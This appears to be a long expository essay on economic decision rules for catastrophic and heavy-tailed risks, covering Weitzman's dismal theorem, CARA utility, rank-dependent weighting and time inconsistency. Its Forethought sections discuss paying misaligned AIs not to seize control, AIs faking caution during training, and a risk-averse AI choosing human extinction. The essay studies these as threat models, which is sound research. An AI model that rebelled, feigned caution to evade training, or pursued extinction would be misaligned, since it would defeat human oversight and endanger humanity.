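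### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's argument requires no new axioms. His model has two periods, with consumption of 1 today and an uncertain amount C about two centuries from now, after any damage from climate change. Utility has the form

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures relative risk aversion, or how strongly someone dislikes risking a given percentage of consumption. For η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With η = 2, for instance, it is −1/C. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is C^(−η).

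Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, which Weitzman treats as the growth of consumption. The argument has four steps.

1. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean m and a known standard deviation s, expected marginal utility is e^(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. In reality nobody knows s, which stands for how strongly the climate and the economy amplify a shock. An analyst begins with a prior distribution for s proportional to s^(−k), a form that favours no particular scale, and updates it on n observations.
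3. She then averages the normal distribution over the values of s that are still possible. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose density falls only as a power of Y, with exponent n + k.
4. Marginal utility grows exponentially as Y falls. An exponential outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite, however many observations there are.

Averaging over s fattens the tail because a small chance of a large s accounts for most of the extreme outcomes. Suppose s is 1 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. The chance that Y falls at least 5 units below its mean is about three in ten million when s is 1, but 31% when s is 10. The overall chance is about 0.3%, roughly 10,000 times the chance when s is 1.

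The tail of Y need not be very heavy. With 50 observations and k = 1, its tail index is 50, compared with less than 1 for war deaths. The extreme risk to consumption comes from taking the exponential of Y. The chance that consumption falls below 1/x is the chance that Y falls below −ln x, which is roughly proportional to (ln x)^(−50) for very large x. This eventually shrinks more slowly than any negative power of x.

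Expected marginal utility determines how much consumption is worth giving up today for one sure extra unit in the future. If it is infinite, any amount is worth giving up for the first tiny unit.

To obtain finite answers, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which everyone dies, and gives death a utility of zero. He derives D from a parameter akin to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption for a lower risk of death. If V is this value as a multiple of present consumption, then

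D = [1 + (η − 1) × V]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η = 2, a V of 100 gives a D of about 0.01, and a V of 1,000 gives about 0.001. Weitzman considers 100 a reasonable rough figure for an individual life but expects a much higher one for civilisation. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed number of observations, expected marginal utility grows without limit as V does.

In one of Weitzman's examples, η = 2 and V = 1,000. The utility of consumption is then 1,001 − 1/C, which is 1,000 at the present level. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life lowers expected utility to 995. Giving up a fraction f of consumption to avoid it leaves a utility of 1,001 − 1/(1 − f), which equals 995 when f is five-sixths. Weitzman reports this willingness to pay as 83% of consumption. The same calculation gives 33% when V is 100 and 98% when V is 10,000.

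Weitzman also gives this reply to proposals to bound utility. A bound makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the bound lies. He applies the argument to climate change because he sees no natural limit to the possible damage. He roughly estimates a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and stresses that these estimates are extremely uncertain.

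### Infinite marginal value and finite policies

Millner divides criticisms of the dismal theorem into those of its relevance to policy, the heavy tail, and the utility function. He finds only the objection to the utility function convincing.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected that an infinite value for the first unit of protection is little help in deciding how much protection to buy. As Millner recounts their argument, the infinite value implies only that one should transfer more than an infinitesimal amount to the future. Karp also found that in a simple lottery, the best transfer was about as sensitive to the rate at which people discount the future as to the probability of catastrophe.

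Suppose utility is −1/C, where C is consumption, and future consumption without savings is zero with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise. With no savings, expected utility is minus infinity and the first unit saved is infinitely valuable, but each further unit is worth less. If savings reach the future with certainty and the future counts as much as the present, the best amount to save is about 6.3% of present consumption. If the probability of zero consumption is one in a million, it is about 0.6%.

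Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, likewise points out that Weitzman's model contains no policies to compare. He asks whether the best policy converges as the analysis includes ever rarer events. Suppose a building code that allows for the worst earthquake in 100 years keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. If the distance changes but eventually converges as the code allows for ever rarer earthquakes, he calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance grows without limit, tail dominance is strong and no best policy exists. Expected utility can diverge even when the best policy converges. For example, if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies.

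Millner replies that the transfer argument requires a safe way to move consumption into the future. Climate catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. He therefore models spending on emission cuts as changing the probabilities of different temperatures without ever guaranteeing safety.

### When expected utility diverges

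Expected utility can be finite even when catastrophes are heavy-tailed. In Nordhaus's simplified model, the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, so 1/C has a tail index of a = k + 1. Expected utility is finite if a is above η − 1, and expected marginal utility is finite if a is above η. If a = 2.5 and η = 3, expected utility is finite but expected marginal utility is infinite.

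Millner's condition for climate policy combines three rates:

1. At high temperatures T, consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ measures how steeply damage rises.
2. The loss of utility therefore grows as T^(γ(η − 1)).
3. The probability density of T falls as T^(−g), where g may rise with spending on emission cuts.

The contribution of high temperatures to expected utility is the integral of T^(γ(η − 1) − g), which is finite only if

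g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Since g is the exponent of the density, the tail index of temperature is g − 1, which must exceed γ(η − 1) for the condition to hold. If the condition holds for every policy, the analysis is straightforward. If it holds only above some level of spending, the best policy must involve spending more than that. If it never holds, no amount of spending short of everything is enough.

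Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, has γ = 2. For g, Millner uses a model in which climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) is about 1.2°C divided by 1 − f, where f is the total strength of the feedbacks. If f is normally distributed, the chance that it falls within a small distance of 1 is proportional to that distance, so the chance that sensitivity exceeds x falls as 1/x. The tail index is therefore 1, and g is 2. The condition then requires η below 1.5. Weitzman's steeper damage function, with γ of about 6.7, lowers the limit to 1.15. A common choice, η = 2, fails in both cases.

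Conte and Kelly give the tail index of the same distribution of climate sensitivity as 2, but the formula for sensitivity implies an index of 1, and 2 is the exponent of the density. If the index were 2, the limit on η under Nordhaus's damage function would also be 2. The result therefore depends on numbers that the evidence does not determine precisely, and Millner says that neither γ nor the effect of policy on g is well established.

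When expected utility is minus infinity for every policy, so is J, and a tail penalty does nothing to solve Weitzman's problem.

### Where the heavy tail comes from

Weitzman's prior for s is itself heavy-tailed, and Millner doubts that anything about consumption growth requires this. He notes that another standard method, the principle of maximum entropy, gives an exponential prior, and says that the tail of Y would then be thin. The tail would indeed no longer follow a power law, but if growth is normal for a given s, expected marginal utility would still be infinite. For a given s, it grows as e^(η²s²/2), which is faster than an exponential prior shrinks. To make the average over s finite, a prior would have to give large values of s much less probability.

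Some critics argue that physics limits how fast the planet can warm. Climate sensitivity describes warming at equilibrium, and the time needed to reach equilibrium rises with the square of the sensitivity. In Millner's simple model, warming after t years cannot exceed an amount proportional to the square root of t, however high the sensitivity. The heavy tail then appears only in the infinite future, where discounting suppresses it.

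Millner argues that consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. Standard damage functions imply that some consumption would remain even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. For η of 1 or more, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, so if consumption reaches zero at any temperature that has a positive probability, expected utility is also minus infinity, even without a heavy tail.

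### Utility near zero consumption

Nordhaus finds those implications unrealistic. Suppose that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might otherwise reduce consumption to zero. With η above 1, society should pay whether the probability of impact is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as governments put a finite value on preventing a death.

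*Economics meets statistics* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2013) works out which utility functions avoid the problem. Absolute risk aversion is the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Suppose it never rises with consumption and relative risk aversion never falls. Then expected marginal utility is finite for every distribution in the paper's model exactly when the integral of absolute risk aversion from zero to some positive consumption level is finite. That integral equals the logarithm of marginal utility at zero minus the logarithm of marginal utility at the higher level, so the condition is that marginal utility at zero is finite. Exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion, meets this condition, but Weitzman's function does not.

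Ikefuji and colleagues conclude that the dismal theorem comes from pairing a utility function with an incompatible distribution. They also argue that economists can learn more about the parameters Weitzman considers hard to know by consulting experts and checking the policies that different values imply. The optimal policies in their own climate model are robust to minor and reasonable changes in its inputs. But V may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and in Weitzman's example a tenfold change in V raises willingness to pay from a third of consumption to five-sixths.

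Millner proposes a smooth alternative, which for η above 1 can be written as

U(C) = −(ν + C/η)^(1 − η).

When ν is positive, utility and marginal utility are both finite at zero consumption. With η = 4 and a very heavy-tailed distribution of growth, the value of a certain unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 10^8 as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. It hardly changes as ν rises above 1, so Millner suggests that values of ν above 1 might suit heavy-tailed risks.

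This stability has a drawback. With η = 4 and ν = 1, utility is −1 at zero consumption and −0.512 at the present level of 1, and it approaches 0 as consumption grows without limit. Losing all consumption therefore lowers utility slightly less than unlimited consumption would raise it, so an even chance of either has higher expected utility than the present. Few people would accept that gamble for themselves, let alone for humanity. A smaller ν makes ruin much worse, but the answer then depends heavily on ν again.

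Millner also uses Chichilnisky's proof against Weitzman. If utility has any bound, even a huge negative one, events of sufficiently low probability do not affect the ranking of two policies, and he concludes that the dismal theorem then no longer matters for policy choice. But the probability threshold again depends on the bound and on the gap in expected utility between the policies. In Weitzman's example with V = 1,000, giving up half of consumption to remove the 0.5% risk raises expected utility from 995 to 999. With a gap of 4 and a bound of about 1,000, the threshold is around 0.07%, well below the probability of the catastrophe, so the ranking can still depend entirely on that catastrophe. For risks above the threshold, the insensitivity result supports neither Chichilnisky's claim that expected utility neglects catastrophes nor Millner's reassurance about the dismal theorem.

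Society's total utility may be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded. Millner gives an example in which people differ in a risk-aversion parameter φ and the utility of zero consumption is −v^(−φ), with v below 1. If v is 0.1, this is −10 for someone with φ = 1 and −1,000 for someone with φ = 3. Each person's utility is bounded, but the sum can be infinite if φ has no upper limit in the population. In a real population, the sum would be finite but could depend mostly on the few most risk-averse people. Millner acknowledges that an unlimited range of φ may be unreasonable.

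Millner's more basic objection is that a world with zero consumption would have no people in it. Weitzman's model averages utility over whoever is alive and keeps the population fixed, so it treats extinction as everyone living with nothing. Millner prefers a rule that multiplies population size by how far average utility exceeds a fixed critical level. An empty world then scores zero, so extinction is a finite loss compared with a world of people living above that level.

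### Later assessments

In their 2021 survey, Conte and Kelly found that the empirical literature neither contradicted nor confirmed Weitzman's heavy tail. Most studies of climate sensitivity started from a uniform prior instead of his power law. They knew of none that had tested whether the far tail of the resulting distribution falls as a power law or exponentially. The distribution of consumption is even harder to establish, because there is almost no evidence on how economies would perform after warming of 7°C or more.

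Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, doubts that more evidence of this kind would settle the dispute. On his reading, Nordhaus and Weitzman largely agree that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. Nordhaus left them out of his 2007 model for that reason, while Weitzman gave them a positive probability for the same reason. Dethier thinks they disagree about which possibilities should count in economic advice, which is partly an ethical question. He suggests comparing the policies each approach would recommend.

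## Curved utility and reweighted probabilities as alternatives to a penalty

Nordhaus, Weitzman and Millner disagree about which utility function suits catastrophes, but all three use the function's curvature to represent all of society's aversion to risk. If it does, an analyst who also subtracts a tail penalty counts the same aversion twice.

### Double counting

The tail-penalised objective J can overstate someone's aversion to disasters by a factor of ten. Suppose the utilities in option B, the gamble on 12 or −1,000, describe a person's choices. She prefers B to the sure 10 of option A as long as the chance of disaster is below about 0.2%. With a risk weight of 0.1 and a 1% tail, J weights the disaster as if it were ten times as likely, so it ranks B below A whenever the chance is above about 0.02%.

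A defender of J has to deny that utilities summarise choices. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Each can either take a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant or have a certain table at the dull one. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. If missing dinner counts as zero and utility summarises choices, Kate can't value the better dinner more than twice as much. Her utility for it is then the same as that of a third diner, Tate, who isn't averse to risk and simply likes the fashionable restaurant's food less. Clatterbuck and colleagues keep risk attitudes separate from utility partly to preserve the difference between Kate and Tate, although they grant that both descriptions may fit the same choices.

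The reply works only if we can say how much better one outcome is than another without asking what anyone would risk for it. This is hard for dinners but easier for lives saved or years lived. If we have such a measure of goodness, we can represent risk aversion in two ways. We can make utility a curved function of goodness and average it using the ordinary probabilities, or we can average goodness itself but give the worst cases more weight than their probabilities, as in J.

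### Constant absolute risk aversion

A standard curve for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α is a positive number. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows. Its absolute risk aversion equals α at every level of wealth, so economists call it constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the curve in detail to AI systems whose goals turn out to differ from those their developers intended. Such a system might try to seize control because it has little to lose. Forethought suggests training AIs to be risk-averse about money and computing power, and then paying them to cooperate.

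In the main example, α is 0.01 and wealth is in dollars. The AI estimates a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans will honour a promised payment of x dollars. The smallest sufficient payment can be derived in four steps.

1. Success brings so much wealth that its utility is practically 1, while failure leaves nothing. Rebellion therefore has an expected utility of 0.5.
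2. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. Cooperation is better when e^(−0.01x) is below 0.01/0.51, or 1/51.
4. This requires x to exceed 100 × ln 51, which is 393.18.

Forethought rounds the answer to $394, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future pay at 10% a year. In general, if P is the chance of payment and S the chance of successful rebellion, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln[P / (P − S)]. This threshold falls to $81 when P is 90%, and no payment is large enough when P is 50% or less. A risk-neutral AI would demand more than half the universe even if it fully trusted the offer.

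The degree of aversion, set by α, can vary widely. With an α of one in a million, the AI is nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000, yet $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation at the same odds. Too much aversion creates a different danger. Once α passed about 0.072, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

One method Forethought proposes for giving an AI this utility curve is to pay it during reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn more of a numerical reward. The trainer sizes each payment so that the utility of the AI's accumulated wealth rises in proportion to the reward it has just earned. If each reward raises utility by 0.1 and α is 0.01, the AI receives $10.54 for the first reward and $69.31 for the ninth. Behaviour that raises expected reward then also raises expected utility on the chosen curve.

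### Why Forethought prefers CARA

Forethought gives several reasons for choosing CARA over other forms of risk aversion, including rank-dependent theories such as J. CARA utility has an upper bound, so a good enough chance of a modest payment beats a small enough chance of any prize, however large. CARA also satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which protects the agent from sequences of trades that leave it worse off for certain.

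Another reason is that independent background risk does not affect CARA choices. If Z is an independent gain or loss that comes with every option, the average of e^(−α(X + Z)) is the average of e^(−αX) times the average of e^(−αZ). The second factor is the same for every option, so Z cannot change the ranking. A trainer can therefore reward CARA choices correctly without knowing what else the AI owns or expects.

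J lacks this property, so an unrelated risk can reverse its ranking of two options. With a risk weight of 0.1, J puts A ahead of B by 8.9 units. If both options also carry an unrelated 2% chance of losing 5,000, that loss occurs in all of the worst 1% of cases under either option. The 1% expected shortfall is then 4,990 with A and 4,990.02 with B, and B ranks higher because of its higher mean. The larger unrelated loss has almost eliminated the effect of B's disaster on the penalty. The analyst can leave the background out and score only an option's own consequences, but she then has to decide which losses belong to the option.

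The rules also treat repeated gambles differently. A CARA agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent copies. An agent maximizing J with a risk weight of 0.02 rejects a single swap of A for B, which gains 2 or loses 1,010. But it accepts a package of 10,000 independent swaps, because even the worst 1% of totals average a gain of roughly 400. If this agent or its copies face many such choices, it therefore has a reason to drop its caution in each one. This argument doesn't work against CARA, which Forethought counts as a sign that a sophisticated AI would not reason its way out of CARA.

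### Objections to risk-averse AIs

The scheme fails against an AI that is nearly sure of winning. A guaranteed payment of $800 has a utility of 0.9997 when α is 0.01, so the AI would still rebel if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Forethought acknowledges this and hopes to use earlier, less capable systems to help make later ones safe. The payments might also fund a rebellion, although small sums add little to the power of systems that already run companies or advise governments.

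Other people could try to outbid the developers. Forethought answers that above a few hundred dollars, the size of an offer hardly matters to such an AI, which cares mostly about whether the payer will keep the promise. This helps only as long as developers are more credible than their rivals, and developers who often test AIs with fake offers would become less credible.

The largest uncertainty is whether an AI that learned caution on small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real opportunity to seize power. Forethought reports initial experiments in which much, but not all, of language models' caution at low stakes carried over to astronomically high ones. But those stakes were hypothetical, and an AI that understood the purpose of its training could pretend to be cautious.

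Of CARA's difficulties, its treatment of losses matters most for heavy tails, because its utility has an upper bound but no lower bound. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI with an α of 0.01 values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, because the utility of that loss is about −485 million. CARA ranks options in the same order as the entropic risk measure, with α in place of t, so it fails under heavy tails in the same way.

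### Curvature and the acceptable risk of extinction

How much risk a planner with curved utility accepts depends heavily on the curve. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when faster growth from AI is worth a risk of extinction. Lecture notes from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) describe the simplest version of the model. A planner chooses how many years to use AI, and each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, with the utility of extinction fixed at zero.

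Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Jones assumed a 1% chance of extinction per year. With logarithmic utility, Jones finds that large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With relative risk aversion γ of 2 or more, the acceptable risk is far lower.

A short calculation explains the difference. Let consumption c start at 1 and grow at a rate g while AI is in use, and let δ be the yearly risk. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

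u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ,

where u′ is marginal utility. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Take g as 10% and δ as 1%, so that the planner stops when this value reaches 10, and suppose it is 6 today. These illustrative figures reproduce Jones's one-in-three result.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
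|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2.4% |

With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk short of certainty. Jones reports that bounded utility still favors caution in "singularity" scenarios of explosive growth.

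Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model growth after AI systems have taken over economic decisions. Outcomes range from abundance under a benevolent AI to immediate or delayed extinction. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and would often prefer not to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk.

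These results don't require a tail penalty, but they depend on how utility behaves at levels of consumption that nobody has experienced. Most evidence about the curvature of utility comes from choices over ordinary sums of money.

### Rabin's calibration argument

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that curved utility cannot plausibly explain much of the caution people show over small sums. Suppose a person who dislikes risk and maximises the expected utility of wealth would decline an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. She must then also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

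The proof compares successive steps of $110.

1. Let D be the utility she would lose with her next $100. Since she declines the bet, gaining $110 adds at most D.
2. Marginal utility falls as wealth rises, so the last $100 of that $110 supplies at most 10/11 of the gain. Once she is $110 richer, losing $100 therefore costs her at most 10/11 of D.
3. By repetition, each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the maximum for the one before. An unlimited gain adds at most D × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which is 11D.
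4. Going down, the minimum cost of each step rises by a tenth. The first $110 costs at least 1.1D, and eight steps, or $880, cost at least 12.6D.

Losing $880 therefore lowers her utility by more than any gain could raise it. The premise is strong, because she must decline the small bet at every level of wealth. CARA utility satisfies it. With α at 0.01, an agent refuses any even chance of losing more than $69.31, whatever the possible gain. This is absurd in a person, but Forethought wants it in an AI choosing between a modest wage and a chance to take over the world.

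An agent who maximizes J can decline the small bet without the absurd result. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the bet has a mean of 5 and a 1% expected shortfall of 100, so the agent rejects it at a risk weight of 0.06. At that weight the agent still accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $1,120.

This advantage depends on considering the bet alone. If her wealth already varies for other reasons, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $10,000, taking the bet lowers her 1% expected shortfall by about $3.50, because the bet's positive mean outweighs the small increase in spread. She would therefore accept it under J. Someone who declines small bets while facing much larger risks elsewhere must be judging each bet separately, whether she uses J or expected utility.

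### Quiggin's and Buchak's theories

John Quiggin's 1982 theory leaves the utilities unchanged and adjusts the weight of each outcome according to its rank. Lara Buchak defended a version of it in 2013 as an account of rational choice. She argues that two people can value the same outcomes equally and still reasonably differ over whether to secure something moderately good or try for something better.

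With outcomes ordered from worst to best, x_1 to x_n, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x_1) + r(P_2) × [u(x_2) − u(x_1)] + … + r(P_n) × [u(x_n) − u(x_(n−1))].

P_i is the chance of getting at least x_i, and the risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. The chooser counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(P_i). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the chooser is risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this to an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. The average is 50, but the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the chooser declines.

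J is a special case, after division by 1 + λ. With tail fraction q, its risk function has two straight pieces:

- r(p) = p / (1 + λ) for p up to 1 − q,
- r(p) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 + λ/q) / (1 + λ) for larger p.

Option B has a 0.999 chance of escaping disaster. With λ at 0.1 and q at 1%, r(0.999) is 0.99, so B's value is −1,000 + 0.99 × 1,012 = 1.88, the same sure amount found earlier by altering the probabilities. Squaring the probability instead gives B a value of 9.98, just below the sure 10. A power of p discounts an improvement more and more as it becomes less likely, whereas J treats all cases outside the tail alike.

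Reweighting can also depend on an outcome's size instead of its rank. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the weighted-linear theory of Bottomley and Williamson, whose example gives an outcome of x dollars a relative weight of 1 / (1 + x^(1/4)). If utility equals money and a gamble has an even chance of paying $0 or $16, the outcomes get weights of 1 and 1/3, and the gamble is worth $4, half its average payoff. An even chance of $0 or $1 is worth 33 cents, two-thirds of its average. Caution therefore grows with the stakes, whereas under J it does not.

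### The Allais choices and the independence axiom

The best-known evidence for reweighting comes from two choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

| Option | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first choice | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Risky, first choice | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Safer, second choice | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| Riskier, second choice | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities can explain both preferences. In each choice, moving to the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The remaining 89% gives the same outcome under either option, so it doesn't affect which has the higher expected utility.

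This reflects the independence axiom, which requires that if X is at least as good as Y, then a p chance of X and otherwise Z is at least as good as a p chance of Y and otherwise Z. Here Z is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

J violates the axiom and fits the usual answers. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The certain million scores 1 + λ. The gamble has a mean of 1.09 and an expected shortfall of zero, because its worst 1% of outcomes pays nothing, so it scores 1.09. The certain million therefore scores higher when λ is above 0.09. In the second choice, both options have an expected shortfall of zero, so the option with the higher mean scores higher, at 0.2 compared with 0.11.

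A defender of expected utility can answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing in a lottery that nobody expects to win. Counting regret as part of the outcome restores consistency, but freely redescribing outcomes can reconcile the theory with almost any choice. The defender can also say that most people are mistaken. The Allais pattern is good evidence of how people choose, but only weak evidence of how they ought to choose when a catastrophe is possible.

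### Inconsistency over time

A stronger argument for the axiom is that someone who breaks it may abandon her own plans. Suppose a warehouse owner faces a 10% chance of a storm. If it comes, she can protect the stock at a cost of 20, or leave it and face a 5% chance of losing 100. She uses J with a risk weight of 0.1 and a 1% tail.

| | Mean | 1% expected shortfall | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, plan to protect | −2 | 20 | −4 |
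| Before the forecast, plan to gamble | −0.5 | 50 | −5.5 |
| After a storm warning, protect | −20 | 20 | −22 |
| After a storm warning, gamble | −5 | 100 | −15 |

She plans to protect the stock if a warning comes. When it comes, she prefers to gamble, although she has learned only what she had planned for. Before the warning, the loss of 100 makes up half of the worst 1% of cases, and protection removes it. After the warning, the loss makes up all of the worst 1%, but protection has become a certain cost.

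A broker can exploit this reversal. The owner will pay 1 in advance to replace the plan to gamble with a commitment to protect, and after a warning she will pay another 1 to cancel the commitment. Compared with never trading, she ends up 1 poorer if there is no storm and 2 poorer if there is one. An owner who maximizes expected utility never reverses her preference this way, because learning of the storm multiplies the difference in expected utility between the two actions by ten without changing its sign.

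Defenders of rules like J have several answers. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will change her mind and refuses to pay for a commitment she won't keep. That stops the broker, but she gives up the plan she thinks best. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan because she judged it best as a whole. She pays the broker only one fee and gets the protection she wanted. But during the storm she must take an action that ranks lower when J is applied afresh. Public bodies can follow through in this way by writing rules in advance, although they have to resist pressure to reconsider them.

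Nested risk measures change the decision rule. The chooser scores the last stage first, replaces it with the sure amount she considers equally good, and then scores the stage before. After a warning, gambling is worth −15/1.1, or about −13.6, and protection is worth −20. Before the forecast, a plan to gamble if warned is worth −2.5 and a plan to protect is worth −3.6. Gambling scores higher at both points, so she plans to gamble and follows the plan after a warning.

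Consistency has a drawback here too, because it makes the strength of the penalty depend on when information arrives, which seems irrelevant to how bad the final losses are. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures in succession, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If J is applied once to the final outcomes, it weights the disaster at ten times its probability. Nested J multiplies by ten at each stage, so it weights the disaster at a hundred times its probability. For the warehouse, nesting makes gambling look better than a single calculation does, at −2.5 instead of −5.

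### When extinction is not the worst outcome

A tail penalty protects against whichever outcomes have the lowest utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used this to argue that risk aversion can favour human extinction. His model includes a very long happy future (probability 1 in 100,000), an equally long and intense miserable one (1 in 10 million), and extinction within a century (1 in 100). The remaining probability goes to a more ordinary future. Preventing extinction makes each of the other three futures slightly more likely, in proportion to its current probability.

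If the long happy future has utility 1 and the long miserable one −1, extinction and the ordinary future are both roughly zero, since they are tiny by comparison. Plain expected utility favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. J with a 1% tail weights each unit of probability on the miserable future 1 + 100λ times as heavily as one on the happy future. The two futures cancel when the risk weight λ is 0.99, and above that J ranks extinction ahead of continued survival.

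Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory, which can reach this result more easily. If r(p) = p², the miserable future gets a weight of about twice its probability, but the happy one gets a weight of one in ten billion, a hundred-thousandth of its probability. Most of the reversal comes from giving so little weight to an unlikely good future. J does not discount good outcomes this way, and with a risk weight of 0.1 it still favours prevention if happy futures are more than 11 times as likely as miserable ones.

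The numbers are disputable because nobody has good evidence about the relative chances of such futures. The result also depends on which policies are compared. An intervention that makes long miserable futures less likely, without hastening extinction, lowers tail risk and raises expected utility, so it ranks above doing nothing under every rule considered here. Someone can also reject extinction because of what it would do to people who have not consented to it, whatever the balance of happiness. Others will take the conclusion as proof that moral choices should not be risk-averse, but this means giving up the tail penalty in the cases that motivated it.

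Curved utility does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed catastrophes. Forethought warns that a CARA agent that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something worse. Paying the AI reduces this danger if it can use the payment to make a catastrophe less severe. If it is more than 90% sure that it can, it would obey instructions that it thinks raise the risk about tenfold. For a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

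### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers respond to such examples by treating very small probabilities as zero. If the cut-off is one in 10,000, both of Pettigrew's extreme futures are ignored, and preventing extinction is better because an ordinary future is better than none. The same policy resolves the St Petersburg game. It also works well for a bet that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, in which one ball in a million wins 5.5 million and every other ball loses 1. The average payoff is about 4.5, but the player will almost certainly lose.

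Any threshold is hard to defend, however. An analyst can divide one likely disaster into many unlikely versions, each below the threshold. Small risks also accumulate. Someone who ignores a one-in-20,000 chance of death on each of 20,000 independent occasions has a 63% chance of dying. She can avoid this by applying the threshold to her whole life, but she must then know in advance which risks will recur.

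When losses are heavy-tailed, ignoring the rarest outcomes can discard most of the expected loss. With a tail index of 1.1, the worst 0.1% of losses account for 53% of the mean. A cut-off at that level gives those losses no weight, while a tail penalty gives them extra weight. People who distrust plain averages over rare extremes therefore disagree about whether to give the extremes more weight or less, as well as how large the change should be.

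### Whose attitude to risk

Anyone using a risk weight must decide whose attitude to risk it should represent. For moral choices, Pettigrew considers whether each person should apply her own attitude or everyone should apply one that reflects the attitudes of the people affected. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the question for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Following Johanna Thoma, they distinguish between deferring to the client's attitude, adopting a required external standard, and choosing any attitude within reasonable limits.

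Deference seems right for an agent that represents someone, such as an assistant that writes letters in the user's name, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds. A saver may be cautious about both each year's investments and her eventual pension, but the safest investments each year can leave her with less in retirement. Stated preferences also change with the wording. In an experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 72% of subjects preferred a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. When the options were described in terms of deaths instead, 78% preferred the gamble.

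Clatterbuck and colleagues lean instead towards having developers offer a menu of agents with fixed or tightly limited attitudes to risk. Matching users to broad classes requires less data than learning each user's preferences. Limits can also exclude reckless agents, such as a self-driving car that adopts a reckless user's risk weight and endangers other people who did not choose it.

Buchak has argued for taking the most risk-averse reasonable attitude when a choice affects many people, or people whose attitudes are unknown. Applied to J, this means using the highest reasonable risk weight. In Pettigrew's model, a weight of 1 is enough to favour extinction, so Buchak's proposal protects humanity only if such a weight is unreasonable or if extinction is the worst outcome on the scale.

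## Ruin, survival and hard limits on risk

If ruin ends everything and is worth exactly zero, multiplying by a probability is the right way to allow for it. Let s be an option's chance of survival and V the expected utility of what follows. The option's expected utility is then

s × V + (1 − s) × 0 = s × V.

In Jones's model, a planner weighs economic growth against extinction by maximising a product of this form. The zero is the value of extinction, a definite state after which nothing else happens, so it isn't arbitrary here.

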